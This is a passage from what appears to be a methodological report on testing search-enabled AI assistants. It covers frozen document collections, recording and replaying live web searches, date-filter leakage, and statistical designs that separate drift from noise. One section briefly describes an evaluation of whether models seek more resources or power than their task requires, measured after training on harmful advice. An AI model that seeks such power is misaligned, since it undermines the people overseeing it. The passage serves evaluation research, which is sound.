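Other research groups use much larger collections that were not built around the test questions. *DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) presents a free search service for testing systems that write long research reports. The service searches two public collections of web pages, ClueWeb22-B and a part of FineWeb. Xu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *RAVine*, test the same kind of system on MS MARCO V2.1, a collection of pages from Microsoft's search engine Bing. They chose a static collection because a valid answer key for long reports is hard to maintain while the web changes.

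| Test | Documents | Age of the documents | Search method | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 100,195 | 2025 | BM25 or embeddings | 830, short answers |
| DeepResearchGym, ClueWeb22-B | About 87 million in English | 2022 | Embeddings, approximate | 1,000, long reports |
| DeepResearchGym, FineWeb | Over 180 million | December 2024 | Embeddings, approximate | Tester's choice |
| RAVine | 10,960,555 | 2021 or earlier | Embeddings, with BM25 as a check | 84, long reports |

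("Embeddings" are the lists of numbers that stand for texts. The date for RAVine is an inference from the use of an earlier edition of its collection in a 2021 competition.)

An exact search compares the query with every document, which takes too long for tens of millions of them. DeepResearchGym instead uses an approximate method called DiskANN, which links each document to similar ones and follows these links towards the query, keeping a list of the L best candidates so far. A larger L makes the search slower but more thorough. Ning and colleagues measured how many of the exact search's top ten documents the approximate search also found. The share was 90.0% with L = 100 and 95.4% with L = 500.

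The missing documents hardly affected the quality of the results, which Ning and colleagues judged by the pages that people had clicked on. The quality score rose only from 39.4 to 39.6, on a scale from 0 to 100, as L grew. Similar documents presumably took the place of the missing ones. Missing a document could do more harm on a question that only one page answers, such as, perhaps, the year a small bridge opened.

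To test whether the small size of their collection matters, Chen and colleagues added web pages until it held 9.8 million documents. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the retriever Qwen3-Embedding-8B but rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25. They conclude that a larger collection doesn't change their findings about retrievers. Qwen3-Embedding-8B did stay ahead, but its lead shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7. They ran this check on only two models, both among the weakest, so it provides little evidence about GPT-5.

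A newer approach starts from a large independent collection and keeps only the questions that its documents can answer. *CMASS* (2026) uses ClimbMix, a set of 553 million web documents that was not built for any test. Its index takes up 559 gigabytes, which is small enough for a university to store. *CORE* (2026), which tests search agents on ClimbMix, accepts a question from BrowseComp-Plus only if an automatic check, a separate AI agent and a human reviewer each find support in the collection for every step of the reasoning. Using an independent collection removes the worry that the documents were picked to suit the questions, but it limits the test to questions that the collection happens to cover.

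### Does the same query return the same documents?

Ning and colleagues say that DeepResearchGym's document rankings stay the same from run to run, arguing mainly that none of its parts changes. They do not report sending the same queries on two dates and comparing the lists. The figures of 90.0% and 95.4% measure how closely the approximate search matches an exact one, not whether its results repeat, since a search can leave out the same document every time.

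BM25 scores documents by counting words, so the same files, software and query should produce the same list, except perhaps where two documents tie. Embedding search is slightly less reproducible because the model that converts the query into numbers is subject to rounding effects, like any other model, and two documents with nearly equal scores could change places. Building DiskANN's links also involves random choices, so a second build from the same documents may differ from the first. A tester should therefore save the finished index and the software versions as well as the documents.

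DeepResearchGym is also a hosted service, so its users depend on the team not to change it. Ning and colleagues publish the code for running it locally, which removes that dependence. In either case, testers can easily check for changes before each test by sending a few hundred saved queries and comparing the results with the stored lists.

### What can still change

Even with fixed documents, a model can word its searches differently from run to run, and the model itself can change. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5, o3 and the Claude and Gemini models through their providers' APIs, so nobody can repeat the 70.1% for GPT-5 once OpenAI changes or retires that version. Ning and colleagues list the same limitation in their work. The results for gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3-32B are easier to reproduce because anyone can keep a copy of the weights.

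Even with open weights, the software around the model can change the score a lot. Tevatron's *BrowseComp-Plus Leaderboard*, which collects results from different teams, lists gpt-oss-120B at high effort with BM25 at 29.2% in August 2025 and at 43.6% on 31 December. Both entries name the same weights and retriever, but the average number of searches rose from 19 to 47 per question. The later set-up probably let the model search for longer, but the column for the surrounding software is empty. A reader who saw only the two scores might think the model had improved by 14 points.

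The same effect appears at the top of the list. The highest score up to February 2026 was 80%, from a system that combined the smaller GPT-5-mini with a search program by openJiuwen. GPT-5 scored 71.7% in the original set-up. The conference version of July 2026 still lists the scores from August 2025, so readers have to check the set-up as well as the model's name before comparing these scores with newer ones.

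Scores also depend on the grader. Chen and colleagues graded the same saved replies in three ways. With Qwen3-32B as grader, scores were up to 2.4 points higher than with GPT-4.1. A simple search for the reference answer in the reply gave scores up to 4.9 points lower. Tevatron now prioritizes Qwen3-32B because its weights are public and GPT-4.1 may not remain available.

Three papers that report accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus grade answers with different models. *Self-Evolving Search Index* (2026) follows the leaderboard in using Qwen3-32B, *ITER* (2026) uses a different Qwen model, and *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (2026) uses GPT-5.1. A difference of two or three points between their results could come from the grader alone. The third paper also uses only 100 of the 830 questions to save money. Running Opus 4 once on the full set with BM25 cost Chen and colleagues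 about $2,044.

A frozen corpus doesn't determine how the model searches it. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), for example, models search the BrowseComp-Plus files with command-line tools and no index. Anyone who repeats a test therefore needs the name and settings of the retriever as well as the name of the collection.

### A substitute for the product's own search

A test that uses a frozen document collection replaces the product's own search and usually leaves out its hidden instructions and filters. The results therefore apply to a model with a substitute search engine and may not reflect how truthful the product is.

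Testers often can't replace an assistant's own search with a frozen collection. Ning and colleagues ran five research systems first with commercial search and then with DeepResearchGym, but they tested a search model from OpenAI and a research system from Perplexity only with the companies' own search. A tester can connect GPT-5 to a frozen corpus through the API, as Chen and colleagues did, but can't make the public ChatGPT website search one.

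The choice of search engine also has a large effect on the score. In Chen and colleagues' test, GPT-5 scored 59.9% with Google's live results, 4 points more than with BM25 on the frozen documents and 10 points less than with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The frozen collection has two advantages over the web: people have confirmed that it contains the evidence for every question, and it has far fewer misleading pages. The 70.1% that GPT-5 scored with Qwen3-Embedding-8B is therefore not an estimate of how often it would be right on the live web.

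Defenders of frozen collections reply that the collections were never meant to estimate this. Chen and colleagues want to compare models under equal conditions and to measure what a retriever contributes. Researchers have asked since 2022 whether better models would make good retrievers unnecessary. GPT-5's gain of 14 points suggests that better models had not done so by 2025. A live test could not have shown this, because search companies do not disclose how they rank pages and may change their methods between runs.

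That is a good reply for claims about causes. It is weaker for claims about which model is better, since these apply to a product only if the models rank in the same order with a different search engine. The results for the two Gemini models show that they may not. The results from DeepResearchGym are more encouraging. Ning and colleagues scored each report by the share of key points it covered, and GPT-Researcher came first with both commercial search and the frozen corpus. The only change in order was between OpenDeepSearch and a system from Hugging Face, which scored 32.9% and 33.0% with commercial search, and 42.8% and 35.2% with the frozen corpus.

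The results for individual questions were less stable than these averages. Scores for how well the cited pages supported a report's claims varied most, and a report on the same question could score well with one search engine and badly with the other. Ning and colleagues take this as a reason to give every system the same search, but it is equally a reason not to use a frozen result to predict how a product will answer a particular question. A tester who wants to rank models should at least use two retrievers and report whether the order changes. Saving the results of a product's live searches would be closer to what its users see.

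### Wikipedia from 2018 and from 2025

Correct answers could become harder to find as a frozen corpus ages. Xie and colleagues tested this with their set of answerable and unanswerable questions. They gave six models the same retriever and two copies of Wikipedia, one from 2018 and one from August 2025. They also tested a live web search and a noisy collection of web text that excluded Wikipedia. The table gives averages over the six models, including the number of tokens used per correct reply, with each search counted as 500 tokens.

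| Source | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions declined | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 2025 | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Wikipedia, 2018 | 71.1% | 47.9% | 900 |
| Noisy web text | 70.1% | 50.1% | 2,607 |
| Live web search | 72.3% | 46.5% | 902 |

The same six models answered almost as accurately with the old Wikipedia as with the one seven years newer. They averaged 59.8% without search, and the old version added 11.3 points while the new one added 11.6. The difference is probably small because many of the questions come from older question sets about settled facts. Xie and colleagues don't report separate results for facts that changed after 2018, where the gap should be much larger.

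The age of the Wikipedia copy had a clearer effect on how often models declined to answer. All six models declined fewer unanswerable questions with the 2018 copy, by 2.3 points on average. Xie and colleagues also found that models decline much more often when the retrieved pages indicate that a question has no answer. The older copy may contain fewer such pages, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

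Poor coverage mainly raised the cost. The models gave nearly as many correct answers with the noisy web text as with the 2025 Wikipedia, but each one cost 3.6 times as much because the models searched more. Xie and colleagues allowed up to ten searches per question. With a stricter limit, the models might have given more wrong answers.

Live search gave the most correct answers and the fewest appropriate declines. Testing with only the 2025 Wikipedia would have underestimated these models' accuracy by about one point and overestimated how often they appropriately decline by almost four. The differences are modest, but a test on frozen documents would make assistants look more careful about unanswerable questions than they are on the web.

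Testers who use an old collection must also decide what date the answer key should reflect. The 2018 Wikipedia, for example, names Theresa May as the British prime minister. A model that repeats this is wrong under an up-to-date key, but a model that names one of her successors is wrong under a 2018 key. The 2018 key measures whether the model reports its documents accurately, not whether its answer is true today.

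## Recording and replaying live searches

A frozen corpus replaces the product's own search. A tester who wants to keep that search can instead let the assistant search the live web once and save the queries, the results and the pages. Such a recorded search has three uses:

| Use | What runs again in June | What it reproduces | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrade the saved answers | Only the grader | The March score | Anything the assistant would do now |
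| Give a model the same saved evidence | The model, without searching | How a model turns fixed text into an answer | Whether it would search, and what it would find |
| Let a new run search the stored pages | The model and its searches | The March web, as far as the recording covers it | Search on the current web |

Suppose that in March the assistant found the history society's page and answered that the bridge opened in 1894. Regrading checks the March answer against the answer key again. Giving the June model the saved page shows whether it still gets 1894 from it. Letting the June model search the stored pages also shows whether it still finds the right page.

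Ning and Li gave a model the same saved extracts twice to measure how much its output varied on its own. A tester can do something similar with a public chatbot by pasting saved text into the question, although the chatbot may treat such a question differently from one it has to research.

### Regrading saved answers

In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recorded 112,000 answers that others can regrade. Between 26 March and 9 April 2026, they put 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, to ten search-enabled models from five providers. They then downloaded the cited pages and had gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, compare them with the answers. Of the 761,495 citations gpt-4o-mini could judge, 30.6% misrepresented the page and 27.1% pointed to an unsuitable type of source, such as a personal blog on a medical question.

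These figures describe citations and don't show how many answers were true. All ten models reached the same conclusion when asked how much vitamin A a gram of fish oil contains, yet the share of citations that misrepresented the cited page ranged from 0% to 100% across models.

Seo and colleagues say that nobody can repeat the collection exactly, because each provider's search tool queries the live web. So they released the answers, the citing sentences, the page addresses and the labels assigned by the grader, gpt-4o-mini. Anyone can recompute the published figures with these on an ordinary computer, without calling any of the ten models. But they did not release the text of the pages. A reader who doubts the labels would have to download the pages again, and some will have changed. A truthfulness test is easier to regrade, because the grader needs only the reply and the answer key.

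Even this recording covers a period rather than a single moment. The share of citations that misrepresented their page was 34.1% up to 2 April and 30.0% afterwards. Seo and colleagues count a rate that shifts by this much as stable. The earlier period supplied only 14% of the citations, so a different mix of questions or models could explain the shift just as well as a change in the web or the assistants could.

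### How a replay works

A new run can search a recording only if the tester controls the search tool. This is possible with an open model, or with a hosted model that accepts the tester's own tool through the API. The tester places a small program between the model and the search engine. During the live run, the program passes on each request and saves:

1. the exact query and its settings, such as region, language and number of results;
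2. the time and the position of the query in the run;
3. the ranked list of results, with titles, addresses and extracts;
4. the text of every page on the list, including those the model didn't open;
5. any failures, such as a page that took too long to load.

The recording needs each search's position in the run because an assistant may send the same query twice and receive different lists. The tester also needs the pages that the original run didn't open, since a new run may open the third result instead of the first. If a page failed to load in the original run, supplying it in the replay would make the test easier.

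On replay, when the model sends a query, the program looks for a stored query with the same words and settings. If it finds one, it returns the stored list of results without searching the live web. When the model opens a result, the program returns the stored text. The tester also has to decide which date to give the model. If the searches were recorded in March but the instructions say it is June, a model asked about the current prime minister may search for June news, which the recording can't contain.

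### When a new query has no match

Replay often fails because the new run words its query differently and the program has no stored result for it. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that ChatGPT hardly ever repeats a query exactly. A different model is likely to diverge further. *LiveBrowseComp* traced the sources of several models' search terms and found that more than half of the queries, and over 60% in later rounds, contained key information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning. A model that guesses differently will therefore search for things that the recorded run never searched for.

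Recording several live runs helps. Let qᵢ be the probability that the assistant words its first query in the i-th way. After K recorded runs, the chance that a new run's first query is missing is

P(miss) = Σ qᵢ × (1 − qᵢ)ᴷ

If a query has 20 equally likely wordings, the chance that a replay uses one that wasn't recorded is 95% after one recorded run, 36% after 20 and 5% after 60. Later queries in a run are harder to cover because they also depend on which results the model has read.

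When the program finds no match for a query, the strictest rule is to return an empty list. This keeps June pages out of the replay, but it penalizes any model that words its queries differently from the one that made the recording. *LiveBrowseComp* observes that models often only rephrase a query after a failed search, and the rephrased query will probably find no match either. The score then falls and the number of declined answers may rise, even though the model's queries may have been good.

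Returning the results of the most similar stored query avoids an empty list. If the new query is "bridge opening year" and the stored one is "when did the bridge open", the substitution matters little. But a vague query may receive the results of a precise one, which makes the new model look better at searching than it is. The most similar stored query may also be about a different bridge. A tester can require a minimum similarity, but raising it to reduce wrong matches produces more empty lists.

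If the program sends unmatched queries to the live search engine, the model always gets relevant results, but some come from the March recording and others from the live web in June. Models whose queries differ more from the recorded ones get more June results, so two models in the same test may search different mixtures. Whichever rule testers choose for unmatched queries, they should report the share of each model's queries that exactly matched a recorded one.

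A replay with many gaps could give a lower score than a test with search switched off, as happened when *LiveBrowseComp* removed the supporting documents from a stored collection.

### Stored pages with a live ranking

Another solution is to store pages instead of answers to particular queries. FutureSearch, a company that provides AI-based research, does this with a tool called RetroSearch. It handles each query in five steps:

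1. Send the query to Google through a commercial service.
2. Look up each result in the stored collection and in other archives.
3. Remove results that have no stored copy.
4. Have a language model write a new extract from each stored page.
5. Return the list in Google's usual format.

Any wording of a query can now bring up results. The text of the pages stays fixed, but Google's current results still determine which pages appear and in what order. If the collection held only the ten pages that Google returned for a query in March, and links turned over as in the study by Kirsten and colleagues, about six would still be in Google's results two months later. RetroSearch would remove the new links, leaving the model with about six pages. FutureSearch reduces this problem by storing 10,000 to 100,000 pages for each task, but the list of results can still change between runs.

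*Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes how FutureSearch fills its collection of web pages. A program reads background material on a task, writes search queries, and derives further queries from those. The team avoided using research agents for this because a collection gathered by one agent might favour similar agents in the test. It still expects some bias, since every model may fail a task if the program misses a page with key information, and the task becomes easier if the program misses misleading pages. The team considers misleading pages harder to collect because there are many ways to reach a wrong answer.

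### Live scores and stored scores

Bosse and colleagues tested how much the stored web changes the results by running eleven model set-ups on 89 research tasks, with both live search and RetroSearch. The tasks included finding a reliable figure, tracing a claim to its origin and judging whether a claim is true. Scores range from 0 to 1.

| Model | Live | Stored | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.51 | 0.46 | −0.05 |
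| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | 0.48 | 0.39 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.45 | 0.46 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.42 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 0.41 | 0.34 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| Mistral Small | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.27 | 0.23 | −0.04 |
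| Gemma 3 | 0.20 | 0.24 | +0.04 |

Nine of the eleven models scored lower with the stored web, and the average difference was about −0.03. The ranking stayed broadly similar. Of the 55 pairs of models, 49 kept their order, five reversed it and one tied (Kendall's τ = 0.80). Strong models remained well ahead of weak ones, but the stored web was less reliable for comparing models with close scores. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.03 on the live web and trailed it by 0.07 on the stored one.

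Each model attempted each task only twice per environment, so chance explains some of these changes. The team collected all results within two months, so it expected changes to the web to have little effect. The difference could be larger with a collection several years old.

The live column doesn't show how the companies' own products perform either. Bosse and colleagues could not connect products such as ChatGPT to RetroSearch, so they tested them only on the live web. ChatGPT with o3 did better there than o3 in the team's own software, although the researchers caution that the sample was small.

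A second comparison suggests the opposite. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with 8 billion parameters, tested it with a fixed collection of relevant documents, and then repeated the tests with live search from the Chinese company Zhipu.

| Test | Stored | Live | Difference between live and stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA (survey-based research questions) | 72.6 | 65.8 | −6.8 |
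| DeepResearchBench (long reports) | 39.9 | 31.7 | −8.2 |
| LocalSearchBench (shops, restaurants and hotels) | 36.7 | 35.3 | −1.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 54.3 | 54.3 | 0.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 78.0 | 73.8 | −4.2 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 85.0 | 81.3 | −3.7 |

(The table's DeepResearchBench is a different test from FutureSearch's.)

Mei and colleagues conclude that the stored search gives representative results because it preserves the "relative ranking" of the six tests by score, although DeepResearchBench and LocalSearchBench change places. They compared results for only one model, so it is unclear whether different models would keep their order. They also call the scores on the three expert reasoning tests nearly identical, but two of those scores fell by about four points. Each test used at most 400 questions, so some of the drop may be chance.

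Live search produced lower scores than stored search in this experiment but usually higher ones in FutureSearch's, probably because the stored collections differed. Mei and colleagues' stored search returned documents selected for their relevance, so it was cleaner than the web, while RetroSearch started from Google's results and removed pages it had not stored. No general correction can therefore turn a stored score into a live one, so a tester has to run both searches on the same questions at about the same time.

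### Asking a live search engine for older pages

A tester who didn't record searches in March may try in June to search the web as it was in March. OpenAI's guide describes no way to request an older cache, but Google and DuckDuckGo let users restrict a search to pages from before a certain date. Researchers who test forecasting often use these date filters. They give a model a question whose outcome is already known and try to hide everything published after the question opened.

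In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested how well these date filters work. They took 393 settled questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, set the cutoff at each question's opening date and collected about 100 pages per question. They used the language model gpt-oss-120b to check each page for information from after the cutoff and rate how much it revealed about the answer.

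| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with information from after the cutoff | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one major leak | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that reveals the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Two people labelled 134 pages, and the model's ratings matched theirs exactly in 76% of cases. Most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings.

The leaks had four main causes:

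- Someone had updated the page. A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- The page displayed newer material beside the article. A 2016 article carried a link to news of a missile launch in December 2023.
- The page gave a wrong date. One claimed a last update in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- Something was missing. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran up to 2025 mentioned no war, which suggested the answer to a question about whether one would start by 2024.

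Leaks were more common with older cutoff dates. About 46% of the pages Google returned for questions from 2021 contained information from after the cutoff, compared with 27% for questions from 2025. A tester who sets the cutoff three months back should therefore find fewer leaks than one who sets it four years back.

The share of affected questions also depends on how many pages the model reads. If five of 100 pages contain leaks and a model reads ten at random, it has a 42% chance of reading at least one of those five.

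El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect on forecasts with the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability that event i happens, and oᵢ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. On 93 yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.244 without documents, 0.242 with leak-free documents and 0.108 with pages that contained major leaks. The leak-free documents hardly helped, so a tester who relied on the date filter could have mistaken leaked answers for forecasting skill.

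This experiment shows the effect under conditions that favour leaks. The researchers chose questions for which at least one page revealed the answer, and in the leaky condition they supplied only the leaking pages. An ordinary search would mix those pages with many that don't reveal the answer.

In a truthfulness test, a leak can also lower the score. Suppose a tester in August 2024 limits the search to pages from before 20 June and asks who the UK prime minister is. An older page, updated in July, names Keir Starmer, and the assistant repeats the name. The answer key for June lists Rishi Sunak, so the answer is marked wrong.

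Checking each search result's content works better than trusting its date. *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for testing forecasts, filters results by their content and even removes scheduled events and speculation about later dates. A model then examined 10,000 results that had passed the filter and found that 137 (1.37%) still contained a later fact. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in 1,000 of the results the model had cleared.

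The remaining rate is low for a single result, but a run reads many. If leaks occur independently, a run that receives 50 results has a 50% chance of seeing at least one:

1 − (1 − 0.0137)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.50

The audit also did not measure how much permissible evidence the filter removed. A strict filter may hide pages that the assistant could have found in March.

A newer model's answers can also draw on facts from after the recording was made. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may extend up to a few months past the cutoff date its developer states, and that a system prompt can reveal later information. FutureSearch estimated the cutoffs of three models whose developers don't publish them by asking the models about events with known dates. When it asked the models for their cutoffs directly, two gave dates that were months off and the third never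 gave one. So even a perfect recording of the web in March can't make a model released in June answer as if it were March. For this reason, Bosse and colleagues expect to replace their stored pages periodically.

### Pages that testers can't save or share

Recordings miss many pages. Seo and colleagues could download only 58.3% of the web addresses that their ten models cited. Failures were concentrated among forums and question-and-answer sites, where 67.9% of citations failed to download, and blogs and social media, where 55.0% did. These sites often block automated downloads. The team argues that the missing pages make its reported failure rates for the models too low, because such sources are often unsuitable. But it also lost many PDF files from research and official sources, which would raise the measured share of unsuitable sources.

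Some cited pages were no longer online. GPT-5 cited a United States climate report on a government website that had closed in June 2025, months before the test. The URL included a tag from OpenAI's search system, so the assistant may have read a stored copy that was no longer available to outsiders. Testers can avoid this problem by saving the text that the search tool returns. If the tool gives them only URLs, they have to download the pages separately and may get a different version or nothing.

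Public archives fill only some of the gaps. RetroSearch falls back on Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, but Bosse and colleagues found that most news sources block Common Crawl's crawler. Coverage is therefore poorest for questions about recent events, whose answers change fastest.

Copyright and website terms also limit what testers can share. Seo and colleagues withheld the text of 231,105 pages because they could not review the terms of every website involved. The large ClueWeb22 collection is available for research only, and users of the search service *DeepResearchGym* must sign a licence before searching the collection. Testers who can't share the pages can still publish their addresses and a hash of each text. Someone who obtains a copy elsewhere can then check whether it is identical, although a changed advertisement or time stamp would alter the hash.

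A tester can also keep the stored pages private and run the search for others. FutureSearch asks outsiders who want to use its tests to contact the company. Outsiders can then use the same stored pages without receiving the whole collection, but they depend on FutureSearch to keep the service running and the pages unchanged.

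## Designing a repeat test that separates drift from noise

Frozen collections and recordings keep the documents the same, but a tester who wants to know how an assistant performs for its users has to test it on the live web, for example in March and again in June. The two scores will probably differ even if neither the web nor the assistant has changed. The tester therefore needs to know how large a difference chance would produce, and how much of any remaining difference comes from the web and how much from the assistant.

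### Three parts of the error

Suppose a tester puts N questions to an assistant R times a day on D days and averages the results. The error of that average has three parts:

Var(S) = σ_q²/N + σ_r²/(N × R × D) + σ_d²/D

- σ_q² is the variance between questions. Another, equally good set of N questions would have given a different score. Only more questions reduce this part.
- σ_r² is the run-to-run variance of the answers to one question. More questions, runs or days all reduce it.
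- σ_d² is the variance of everything that moves all of a day's answers together, such as a slow search service or a fault on the provider's servers. Only more days reduce it.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the variance between questions from the run-to-run variance and criticises testers who report only one of them. Repeating the same questions shows the run-to-run variance but not the variance that comes from the choice of questions. A tester can ignore the choice of questions only if no questions outside the list matter, but a truthfulness test usually stands for the many other questions that users might ask.

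Wang's formula has no term for variation between days. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) describes an error that behaves the same way, which comes from the choice of AI model to grade the answers. A strict grader lowers every mark, so adding questions doesn't remove the error. In Messing's simulations, ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true value less often as the number of questions grew, because they narrowed around a score that the grader had shifted. In data on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about graders.

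### The fall from 80% to 76%

All numbers for the March and June case are invented. Of the 500 questions, 50 changed from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right, and 420 kept their grade. If the tester treats the two runs as unrelated samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20/500 + 0.76 × 0.24/500) ≈ 2.6 points

The fall of 4 points is then 1.5 standard errors (z ≈ 1.5). By convention, a difference counts as significant if z exceeds 1.96, which chance alone produces in 5% of cases.

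The March and June runs used the same questions, and most questions that were hard in March were still hard in June. A paired analysis uses this by scoring each question's change as −1 for a loss, +1 for a gain and 0 otherwise.

variance of the changes = 80/500 − (20/500)² ≈ 0.158

standard error = √(0.158/500) ≈ 1.8 points, so z ≈ 2.2

The same scores now look like a significant fall. A tester can plan such a test before any results exist by using Wang's rule of thumb that the paired error is usually close to √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the accuracy and N is the number of questions. For 80% accuracy and 500 questions, that also gives 1.8 points. In one of Wang's examples, with 164 programming problems and models that solve about half of them, two models have to differ by 11 points to count as different in an unpaired analysis and by 8 in a paired one. If the tester also averages many answers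 to each problem, the required difference falls to 2 to 4 points.

Now assume that a shared daily error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points affects each score. The difference contains two such errors, one from the day in March and one from the day in June:

standard error = √(1.8² + 1.5² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.8 points, so z ≈ 1.4

The fall is no longer significant. The table shows what the tester could gain by collecting 2,500 answers in each period instead of 500, if run-to-run variation accounts for the whole paired error of 1.8 points.

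| Design in each period | Answers | Standard error | z for a fall of 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 questions, once on one day | 500 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 500 questions, five times on one day | 2,500 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 2,500 questions, once on one day | 2,500 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 500 questions, once on each of five days | 2,500 | 1.2 | 3.2 |

Collecting the same number of answers over five days instead of one nearly halves the error. Even an unlimited number of questions on a single day would leave an error of 2.1 points and a z of 1.9.

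The table's assumption favours repeated runs. If half of the paired variance came from real differences in how individual questions changed, the five-day design would have an error of 1.7 points and a z of 2.4. Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, run-to-run variation is usually larger than the variation from the choice of questions, but those tests involved no web search. A careful tester would also use a threshold of about 2.3 instead of 1.96 for the five-day design, because ten days are a small sample for estimating the daily error. The days also have to be independent, since five consecutive days during the same search fault are hardly better than one.

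### How large is the daily part?

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) put 150 newly written news questions a day to six chatbots for 14 days. Average accuracy was 88.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points across days, which is close to the 1.5 points assumed here.

Most of that variation could be ordinary chance, however. Six chatbots and 150 questions make 900 answers a day, and if each answer had an independent 88.1% chance of being correct, the daily average would have a standard deviation of

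√(0.881 × 0.119/900) ≈ 1.1 points

The chatbots also answered the same questions, so a hard question could make several of them fail at once and increase the variation. That leaves little variation for a shared daily error to explain. The daily error could still be larger for a single assistant, because a fault at one provider barely changes an average over six chatbots.

A tester can estimate the daily part for one assistant by the same kind of subtraction:

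σ_d² ≈ (variance of the daily scores) − σ_r²/(N × R)

In the invented case, the daily scores would have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points from run-to-run variation alone, and about 2.0 with the assumed daily error included. Measuring σ_r² requires at least two runs of each question on the same day. Wang recommends calculating it from the answers to each question rather than from the spread of a few total scores. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate based on total scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate based on individual answers. The variance of the daily scores can't be calculated this way, and five days give an imprecise estimate. If the daily scores are roughly normally distributed, the 95% interval for their true standard deviation extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed value.

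The daily error probably also differs between models. *GardenBench* (2026) gave many models the same tasks every day. From 17 to 31 August 2026, the scores of Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 Mini stayed close to their averages, while those of DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro fluctuated most. The fluctuations may be a sign that models improve and degrade after release, as *GardenBench* suggests, but run-to-run variation would produce similar fluctuations.

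The time of a test may also affect its results. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) repeatedly gave one model a physics task, with ten measurements at each time point. It found no significant long-term drift, but the averages varied with the day of the week. The hourly pattern also seemed to differ between weekdays, though the evidence for this is visual inspection of one model's results. Still, someone who tests on a Monday morning in March and a Friday evening in June can't rule out the schedule as the cause of a difference, and using the same weekdays and hours in both periods requires no extra tests.

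### Checking the test on a system that hasn't changed

In October 2026 Kaplan proposed treating a test of model behaviour like a laboratory scale. Before trusting a scale, a laboratory weighs the same object twice, weighs an object of known mass, and states the smallest difference the scale can show.

A null test compares two samples of answers from an unchanged system, like weighing the same object twice. Kaplan did this with 40 set-ups of two small open models, using questions about whether a model would seek more resources or power than its task required. The two samples typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 set-ups, matching the expected 5%. Ten such set-ups would have meant that the intervals were too narrow.

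A null test on a search assistant must include every source of variation in the real comparison except the change under study. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) shows how easily a tester can leave one out. In that study, chatbots with web search rated the same list of items repeatedly in the weeks before the American midterm elections of November 2026. Answers from different days differed clearly more than answers from the same day, even when the days were consecutive. The likely cause was the order of the items, which stayed the same within a day but changed the next day. According to the study, news was an unlikely cause, because the jump appeared for every model and one more day of news can hardly change the verdict on something a president did months or years earlier. A tester who shuffles the questions between March and June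 should therefore also shuffle them between the two halves of the null test.

Same-day repeats also miss error that varies from day to day. A second null test, run on two neighbouring days, would include it, although nobody outside the company can be sure that a hosted assistant stayed the same overnight.

### Known doses

To show that a test can detect a change, the tester has to create one of known size. Kaplan did this by varying the proportion, or dose, of harmful medical advice in a model's training. When the reasoning model answered without reasoning, its share of acceptable answers to the questions about resources and power fell by 5 points at a dose of 25%, 15 at 50%, 30 at 75% and 43 at 100%. The drop grew with the dose, so the method was measuring a real effect.

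A tester who can't retrain ChatGPT can still simulate a fall in its score by mixing the saved replies of two models. If model A scores g points higher than model B, replacing a randomly chosen share s of A's replies with B's should lower the score by about s × g points. GPT-5 led GPT-5-mini by 23 points in Kale's test without search, so replacing a fifth of GPT-5's replies with GPT-5-mini's should lower the score by about 4.6 points. If the tester's procedure often fails to flag that mixture, it would also often miss a real fall of 4 points.

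With a frozen corpus, the tester can also remove the supporting documents for a known share of the questions to measure how sensitive the score is to lost pages. The tester can't predict exactly how far the score should fall, because the model may know some of the answers or find them in other documents.

### How much change "no change" can hide

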